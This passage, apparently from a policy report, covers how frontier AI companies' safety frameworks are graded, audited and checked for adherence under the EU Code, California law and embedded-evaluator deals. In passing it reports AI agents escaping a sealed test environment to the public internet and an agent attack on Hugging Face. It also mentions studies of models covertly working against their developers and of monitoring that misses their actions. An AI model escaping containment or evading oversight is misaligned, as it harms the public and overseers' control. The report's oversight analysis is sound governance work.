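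The paper grades only invented frameworks, as an illustration. It advises against combining the marks into an overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else. It also argues that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately decide whether frameworks are adequate. Ten months later, the Code gave companies the task of first assessing whether their own frameworks are adequate.

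### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The French non-profit SaferAI has done the most detailed grading of real frameworks. It first rated companies out of five, and all fell far short of "strong" risk management, a grade above four, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. In July 2025 it released new ratings based on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. The full study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), followed in December and assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had also promised to publish a framework but had not done so.

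The criteria come from a 2025 paper in which Siméon Campos and colleagues adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance to AI. Under this approach, a company first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then chooses measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and pairs each with a measure of how well its safeguards must work. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must meet their required level, and the company must show that this keeps the risk within its tolerance. If the safeguards cannot meet that level, the company must stop.

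Stelling and colleagues turned this approach into criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0 per cent if it does not mention the subject, 10 per cent for a bare acknowledgement, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent for progressively fuller coverage. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

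One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. The team published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, which covered 65 criteria for each of twelve frameworks.

### One criterion, from text to score

Under criterion 2.1.1.1 of the checklist, a framework must clearly set out a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk the company is willing to accept, for each area of risk. The tolerance can be a scenario described in words instead of a number.

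Meta's framework scored 75 per cent, the highest of the twelve. It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI scored 50 per cent. It gave figures for harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it did not define its phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" and expressly set no acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned models.

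Meta's 75 per cent then feeds into its overall score in four steps:

1. The criterion counts for a third of the score for defining a tolerance. The other two-thirds depend on attaching probabilities to the harms, where Meta scored 10 and 0 per cent. The result is 28 per cent.
2. That result makes up 80 per cent of the score for setting a tolerance. The rest depends on the process for choosing one, where Meta scored zero, so the figure falls to 22 per cent.
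3. Setting a tolerance makes up 35 per cent of risk analysis and evaluation. Meta scored 29 per cent on the remainder, which covers thresholds, safeguards and pausing, and this brings the dimension to 27 per cent.
4. The average of that figure and Meta's scores in the other three dimensions (23, 20 and 15 per cent) is 21 per cent.

A different grader could reasonably have given Meta a lower score, because a list of disasters to prevent specifies which harms matter but not how likely a disaster must be before the company considers the risk too high.

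### Low scores, and a low ceiling

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
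| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. It scores 54 per cent, three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest score on each criterion tends to select scores that graders set too high. A practice that works at one company also might not work at another.

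Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best practice. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt all three without developing new methods. Yet eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit. The best practice scores lowest in risk analysis, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require.

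Several of the weakest results concern matters that the Code also covers:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine frameworks scored zero for looking for risks outside their existing categories, and the other three scored 10 per cent or less.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards against it was 6 per cent. Most companies described research they intended to do, with few concrete measures.
- **Strength of safeguards.** No framework scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
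- **Stopping.** No framework scored above 50 per cent for a clear commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short.

The frameworks did relatively well on procedures for deciding whether a model may proceed, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent in this area. Most companies had described how they would make the decision, but had said much less about what level of risk should lead them to stop a model.

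### Frameworks that changed during and after the grading

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and in both cases the changes lowered some scores. xAI's version of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

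In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, and formally allowed itself to consider competitors' models when judging whether the extra risk from its own was acceptable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can reflect lessons learned, or a change only in what a company discloses, but they object that neither company explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell which was the case. The AI Office would learn the reasons for such edits from the Code's changelogs, but the public might not.

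Anthropic's score is out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic later changed its pause commitment, explaining the change at length when it released version 3. Meta's score is probably out of date too, because Meta has since published a framework with more detail on identifying risks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the figures in the table are best read as a record of the frameworks in 2025.

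### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

The panel had seven outside experts, not all of whom graded every subject. They received a file of evidence on each company, gathered up to 3 June 2026, and gave letter grades against an absolute standard. Each expert decided how to weight the four indicators for frameworks, and the institute averaged the grades. The assessment was completed before the attack on Hugging Face and before enforcement began in the EU.

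The reviewers found that the five published frameworks had become fuller but still rarely included numerical thresholds. They also asked who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement, and Meta's framework gave the company's board no power over deployment. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no one had explicit authority to apply them.

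Reviewers were also concerned about how long commitments would last. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", although Anthropic received the highest grade.

The lowest grades are harder to interpret because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to grade. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly more credit than the other two for having dedicated safety teams, so both were graded only one step below xAI, which does have a framework.

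### How far can the scores be trusted?

Neither assessment shows how closely independent graders would agree. At SaferAI, reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already given, and the team discussed differences until few remained. This makes the scores consistent, but a new team that hadn't seen them might have scored differently. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could come from general agreement or from a wide split. It also lists OpenAI's overall result, an average of 2.28, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so it is unclear whether its grade fell.

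Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score a passage differently, but note that they have published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check each one and disagree. This is a good answer for individual scores, but it supports the ranking less well because small differences add up. If Meta had received 50 per cent on the criterion worked through above, its total would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, and its lead over Google DeepMind is only about 0.75 points. Many such disagreements would still leave Anthropic ahead of Cohere, but they might change the order of companies in the middle of the table.

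The rankings also depend on the weights, which reflect the researchers' view of what matters most. Anthropic leads OpenAI because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about a fifth of the total, with the rest divided equally, OpenAI would come first. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, would drop from third to fifth if governance were left out. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is relevant to G42's ranking above Meta and Google DeepMind. The panel for the AI Safety Index had no fixed weights, which avoids imposing one group's priorities but makes it harder to explain why two companies received different grades.

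Other graders have ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues reply that the other ratings also count things like safety research, while theirs covers only commitments in the framework. That explains much of the difference with AI Lab Watch, but it is less convincing for the AI Safety Index, which put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on frameworks alone, though its panel reviewed later evidence.

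The two projects agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks and that thresholds are too vague. However, the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare the file for its panel. The panel assigned its own grades, but the agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would have provided.

The most serious objection to this kind of grading is that it rewards companies for writing things down. Amazon scored highest on protecting its models from theft, at 74 per cent, after describing its security in nearly three pages that named particular encryption standards. The score mostly reflects the quality of that description, though the security itself may well be excellent. A company could also earn good marks for a precise capability threshold that was far too high to identify a dangerous model. Companies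 outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capabilities got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may have good ideas that the leaders should adopt, or they may find it easy to make ambitious promises that nobody expects them to carry out soon.

Stelling and colleagues concede most of this. They say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company with strong internal practices but little detail in its framework will score too low. But they argue that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so leaving out the detail is itself a failing. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard to show how far AI companies are behind industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

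These replies justify the scores as a measure of public accountability, but they do not support the study's further claim that a framework with high scores would also do well on broader rubrics such as the one from 2024. That rubric's first criterion is whether following the framework would keep risks acceptable, which counting commitments cannot establish.

### What the scores can say about adequacy under the Code

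SaferAI applied the same criteria to every company, whatever its models could do, but adequacy under Measure 1.3 depends on the risks of each developer's own models. No single score therefore makes a framework adequate. Cohere's 8 per cent might be enough for a company whose models pose little systemic risk, even though Anthropic's 34 per cent might be too little for a company at the frontier.

The criteria also differ somewhat from the Code in content. None of the 65 criteria covers when the developer expects to reach its next risk tier, so a framework could omit the forecasts that the Code requires without losing marks. Two of the three criteria for defining a risk tolerance call for probabilities, which the Code does not require. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and suggest that future work could align the two.

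The 54 per cent ceiling matters for the Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement. If the best public practice in the AI industry reaches only about half of what older industries would expect, a developer could match its strongest competitors on every point and still have serious gaps. Whether its framework was adequate would then depend on whether the AI Office read the requirement as a comparison with other AI companies, which would favour the developer, or with the best available risk management, which would not.

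The study by Stelling, Yang and colleagues comes closer to the Code's own terms because it compared company practice with the Code's third draft. It can show that several companies already do something set out in a measure, which makes it hard for others to call that measure impractical. It was not designed to judge whether any company does enough, and the drafters later rewrote the measures on adequacy. The Future of Life Institute went further in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), concluding that companies' practices fell short of standards including the Code. Its examples included missing independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds. The institute links its indicators to the Code's commitments, but in the 2026 edition it gave reviewers these links only as background and told them to use their own judgement.

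The assessments are most useful for finding elements that a published framework lacks. For example, SaferAI found that only Google DeepMind covered all four main areas it looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, which it treats as a loss-of-control risk. These areas are close to the four risks for which the Code requires tiers. Judging by the published texts, each of the other signatories in the study still had to add at least one area or explain its absence.

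They may have done so in the versions they gave the AI Office. Mistral is the clearest example of the public grades' limits. It has signed the Code but received an F because it had not published a framework. If it has a model with systemic risk, it should still have given the AI Office a framework, and only the AI Office and Mistral would know how good it is.

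## How can a reviewer tell whether a developer follows its framework?

Grades such as SaferAI's cannot show whether a developer keeps its promises. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires the developer to list its own lapses. To check that list, an outsider has to turn the framework's promises into statements that evidence could confirm or refute, then obtain that evidence.

### Turning a promise into a test

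Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no practical guidance on how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, so they wrote some in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They use "compliance" for what the Code calls "adherence", and they don't address whether a framework is adequate. Co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs the AI Office's Scientific Panel.

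Homewood and colleagues describe three methods. A reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, which takes few resources but leaves a lot to interpretation. In the second method, the company first translates its promises into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that affect risk. A promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might become five controls, including two named staff who monitor it and a review meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. In the third and most elaborate method, the reviewer grades how mature each process is on a five-level scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

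Some commitments are worded so that a developer cannot break them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company complies with this whether or not it ever consults an expert. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such wording with conditions under which the company must consult someone.

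OpenAI made a firmer promise in its 2025 framework, to have third parties audit its security controls. The wording may have changed since, but the promise is a good one to practise on. A reviewer could break it down like this:

| Statement to test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm audited the controls in the past 12 months | A contract, a dated report and the firm's own confirmation | Only an internal review, or an older report |
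| The audit covered the systems that matter most | A scope document listing the storage of model weights and the environments where agents are tested | A scope limited to office IT or the public product |
| OpenAI fixed what the auditor found | Repair tickets with owners and dates, and board minutes on serious findings | Findings still open, or closed without any change to the system |
| The fixes still work | The reviewer tries to reach the internet from a sealed test environment and fails | The attempt succeeds, or logs show unapproved connections |

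The 12-month period and the list of systems are the reviewer's interpretation of the promise, so the reviewer and the company should agree on them beforehand. These choices also determine the result. For example, an audit limited to the systems that hold customer data might satisfy the wording of OpenAI's promise, but it would not have covered the test environment from which the company's agents escaped in July 2026.

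The evidence in the table comes from all four tiers that Homewood and colleagues distinguish. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is easy to provide and reveals little confidential information, but it shows only how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether a process exists. Operational evidence comes from interviews, team messages and watching people work, and it can uncover undocumented shortcuts. Technical evidence includes system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests. A log made at the time is usually harder to embellish than a recollection, but an interview may be the only way to learn why somebody overrode an alarm.

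Checking whether a developer follows its framework depends on what the developer hands over. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), while OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which relies on another outlet for this detail. No court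 has tested these allegations. If the one about the subpoenas is right, a reviewer with only a contract rather than subpoena power could also expect trouble getting internal records.

### What the Code already supplies

The AI Office gets some of this evidence without asking. In each Model Report, a signatory must describe how it decided to proceed with the model, and the Office can compare that account with the decision process in the framework. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions has occurred and the signatory hasn't updated the report, it has broken a commitment, and the Office can use the report to show this.

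The Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a reader see whether the model really attempted a task or whether, for instance, a software fault ended the attempt early and lowered its score. If a fault affected 5 per cent of a large set of outputs, five random samples would include an affected one only about 23 per cent of the time. A reviewer would need 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must add any particular run that materially changes the understanding of a risk.

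The outside evaluators whose reports go into a Model Report keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality. The company must explain why it chose them and describe the access, time and resources they had. It can instead arrange for the evaluators to give the AI Office this information directly. This is preferable because a company may be tempted to overstate the access it gave.

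After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. It must also give them the version with the fewest safeguards, because an evaluator who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or its safeguards are blocking it. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators must be able to read that reasoning.

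Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

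These rules concern tests of models. An evaluator can discover that a model is more dangerous than its developer reported, which may be a sign that the developer skipped an evaluation or did it carelessly. But the Code gives the evaluator no right to read board minutes or question the manager who approved the release. No measure in the Code requires an outside review of whether a developer follows its framework.

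### When may a developer skip outside evaluation?

Before release, outside evaluators must normally test the model alongside the company's own team. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions.

One exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A reviewer could ask for the call, its terms and the reasons for rejecting applicants. A call that offered two days of access to a heavily filtered model would not be a serious search.

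The other covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, under Appendix 2. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if:

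- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- no known difference in its design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. A cheaper version of last year's model might not need outside testing for biological weapons but still need it for cyberattacks, because the company has given it new tools. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

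The exception saves scarce testers from examining near-copies. Its weakness is that the company itself judges how similar the models are, using lightweight benchmarks. The company must justify the exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least check the reasoning.

### Who reviews, and who pays?

No single profession has all the skills for an adherence review. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) highly for review experience and for handling secrets, but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the study appeared. The suggested remedy is to combine them, and the study offers packages at three levels of ambition:

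| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several domain experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | A few controls | A full set of controls |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
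| After a failure | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues consider the first two packages feasible for leading companies, but the minimalist one would reveal very little. A reviewer who reads only organisation charts and minutes cannot find a skipped evaluation unless it is recorded in the minutes, and a company that chooses the review date can wait until its records look good.

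Companies usually choose and pay their own reviewers, which creates a conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which also reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had called for standards for independent evaluators. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control when reaching conclusions. It does not specify when a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent, although the same contract could be trivial to an accounting firm and provide half the income of a small non-profit.

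METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it model access and free usage, some of which supports its other research. METR therefore still depends on companies' willingness to give it access, and they may also control what it publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top, so readers could at least consider it when judging the findings.

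A regulator could choose the reviewer and send the developer the bill, which would separate payment from selection.

### How much assurance does a review give?

An independent reviewer who reports no violations may have spent a week with a slide deck or a year inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews. At level 1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

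Adherence to a framework involves the whole organisation, so a proper review would need something close to level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. For example, a finding in March that a company followed its framework would carry an explicit warning once the company had reorganised its safety team in May. The nearly 50 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work if auditing spreads, so the recommendations warrant some caution, though the levels are useful regardless.

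The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six days may be enough to reconstruct a single attack, but a reviewer would need longer to establish whether a company has kept dozens of promises over a year.

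### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company for months could see far more. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Martino Lena notes that only days before its pledge, Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. She argues that outsiders should not have to rely on a company's good faith for access.

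OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
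- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. This is far more access than outside testing of a finished product involves, but it falls short of the September promise. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Control over interviews would be especially damaging to an adherence review, because the developer might leave out the engineer who knows about a skipped test.

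Apollo's publication terms, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than a simple veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment.

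The four assignments could produce evidence about whether OpenAI follows its framework, although none of them, as described, is a review of that question. For example, if the framework promises monitoring of internal agents and METR finds that the monitoring misses a large class of actions, either the promise was inadequate or OpenAI has not properly carried it out.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Code's ban on retaliation protects evaluators, and its text on a healthy risk culture covers people who inform the authorities. Neither seems to cover an employee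 who confides in a private evaluator, though whistleblower law may still help.

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. As public officials, team members would not depend on the company for fees or future contracts. Staffing would be a problem because placing four people at each of 15 companies would take 60 people, and the AI Office's safety and compliance teams have only 72 between them. The Commission's existing powers cover model evaluations and requests for information, so a permanent presence would probably need either the developers' consent or a new law.

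### Audits required by law

The EU already requires outside audits of this kind for very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, they must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The audit covers their legal duties and any commitments made under the Act's voluntary codes of conduct. Auditors must have access to all relevant data and premises, and their fee may not depend on the result. They give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or justify not doing so.

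A social media company that signs a voluntary EU code must therefore let an auditor check whether it keeps its commitments, but AI developers that sign the AI Code have no such obligation. The social media company still chooses and pays its auditor, so this arrangement does more to ensure auditors' access than their independence.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has required large developers to publish and implement a framework since January 2026. Penalties run to $1 million per violation and cover materially false statements about compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have added annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030, according to a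 California State Assembly analysis. The legislature dropped the audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. This is plausible, because the public would not learn of a quiet lapse unless an employee reported it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, gives a more favourable account of SB 53's design. Because companies know most about the risks, the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check. The report treats this as a first step and urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Ziosi was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, which divides the work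 between company and regulator in much the same way.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a state-recognised tier of verification organisations and a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI developers' compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months. But developers still don't have to commission an audit. On 18 November, experts advising the governor recommended compulsory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and release, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety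 Standards* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, two years before the date in California's abandoned clause. Starting that early would put pressure on a young profession, but it would also create the steady demand that accounting firms need to justify training people for the work.

### Leaks, capture, cost and scarce expertise

Developers' most serious worry is probably security. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. With AI, there is the further danger that an outside tester fails to contain the model. OpenAI has disclosed that its testing partner Irregular misconfigured an environment that should have been sealed, which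 let models reach the public internet.

Companies can limit the first danger with supervised reading rooms, vetted reviewers and records of every file opened. The second hardly arises in an adherence review, because reviewers mostly read documents and interview people. They don't need the model's weights to check whether a team ran a promised evaluation in May.

Capture is harder to prevent. Reviewers want to keep their clients, and a reviewer who also sells the company model evaluations has even more to lose from a bad report. Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, since a firm known for easy passes gives its clients little credibility. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. The field is small enough to need such rules. Since working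 on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author now works at the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a regulator would find few experts with no ties at all.

The cost of an outside review matters most to small developers, because part of it is the same for companies of any size. A prior internal review makes the outside one shorter, and the Code's framework assessment could serve as that internal review if the company documented it properly. For the largest developers, senior engineers' time is likely to be a bigger burden than the fee.

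Evaluation science is also immature. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test setting. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but less so for judging adherence, because whether a company ran the tests it promised and stopped when its rules required it to does not depend on how well those tests predict behaviour.

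Strict reviews could also make frameworks worse. A company that expects an auditor to check every promise has a reason to promise less, and the easiest framework to follow is one full of "may" and "where appropriate". The Code sets minimum content for frameworks, but defines it too loosely to fully prevent this. If a promise is too vague to test, reviewers should therefore report that as a separate finding, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, and not count the promise as kept.

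## What criteria would make an adequacy review meaningful?

A developer can keep every promise in its framework and still run unacceptable risks, because the promises may be too weak. An adequacy review is supposed to find this out, so it tells people something only if an inadequate framework would probably fail it. Measure 1.3 of the Code does not explain how to achieve that. The Code's other provisions and the research on frameworks support nine criteria:

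| Criterion | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The reviewer states the standard in advance | The standard shifts to fit what the company already does |
| The reviewer judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | A framework passes because it has the right headings |
| The review can end in a negative conclusion | Every framework passes |
| The review covers the next 12 months of capability growth | Safeguards suit today's models but come too late for the next ones |
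| The reviewer compares developers | An unusually lenient company looks normal |
| The company gives reasons for its value judgements | A lenient choice passes as a technical detail |
| The company repeats the review when the framework or the risk changes | An old result covers a weaker text or a more dangerous model |
| Failure has a consequence | The company files a bad result and carries on |
| The company publishes enough for outsiders to check | The public has to take the result on trust |

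### A standard that a framework can fail

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has criticised the US government's informal testing of AI models as obscure, untraceable, almost impossible to dispute and based on poorly defined criteria. Neither a company that fails such a test nor anyone who doubts a pass can show that the result is wrong.

The bigger danger with frameworks is a standard that the company's existing safeguards meet automatically. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no explicit risk tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses. A reviewer who starts from those safeguards will tend to find them adequate. An explicit tolerance also lets others see when the company later weakens its standard.

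A standard written in advance may miss the most serious flaw, because reviewers learn as they go. They should be free to report problems the standard does not cover, and to change the standard for the next review if they record why. They should not relax it after seeing the results.

The standard should also specify which findings would make the framework inadequate, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a review instead passed frameworks whenever danger had not been proven, the easiest way to pass would be to test very little.

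The reviewer could use a middle result, "adequate if the company makes these changes by this date", which would become "inadequate" if the company missed the date. A company might otherwise object that "inadequate" is a crude verdict on a long document with one gap.

### Do the safeguards reduce the risk enough?

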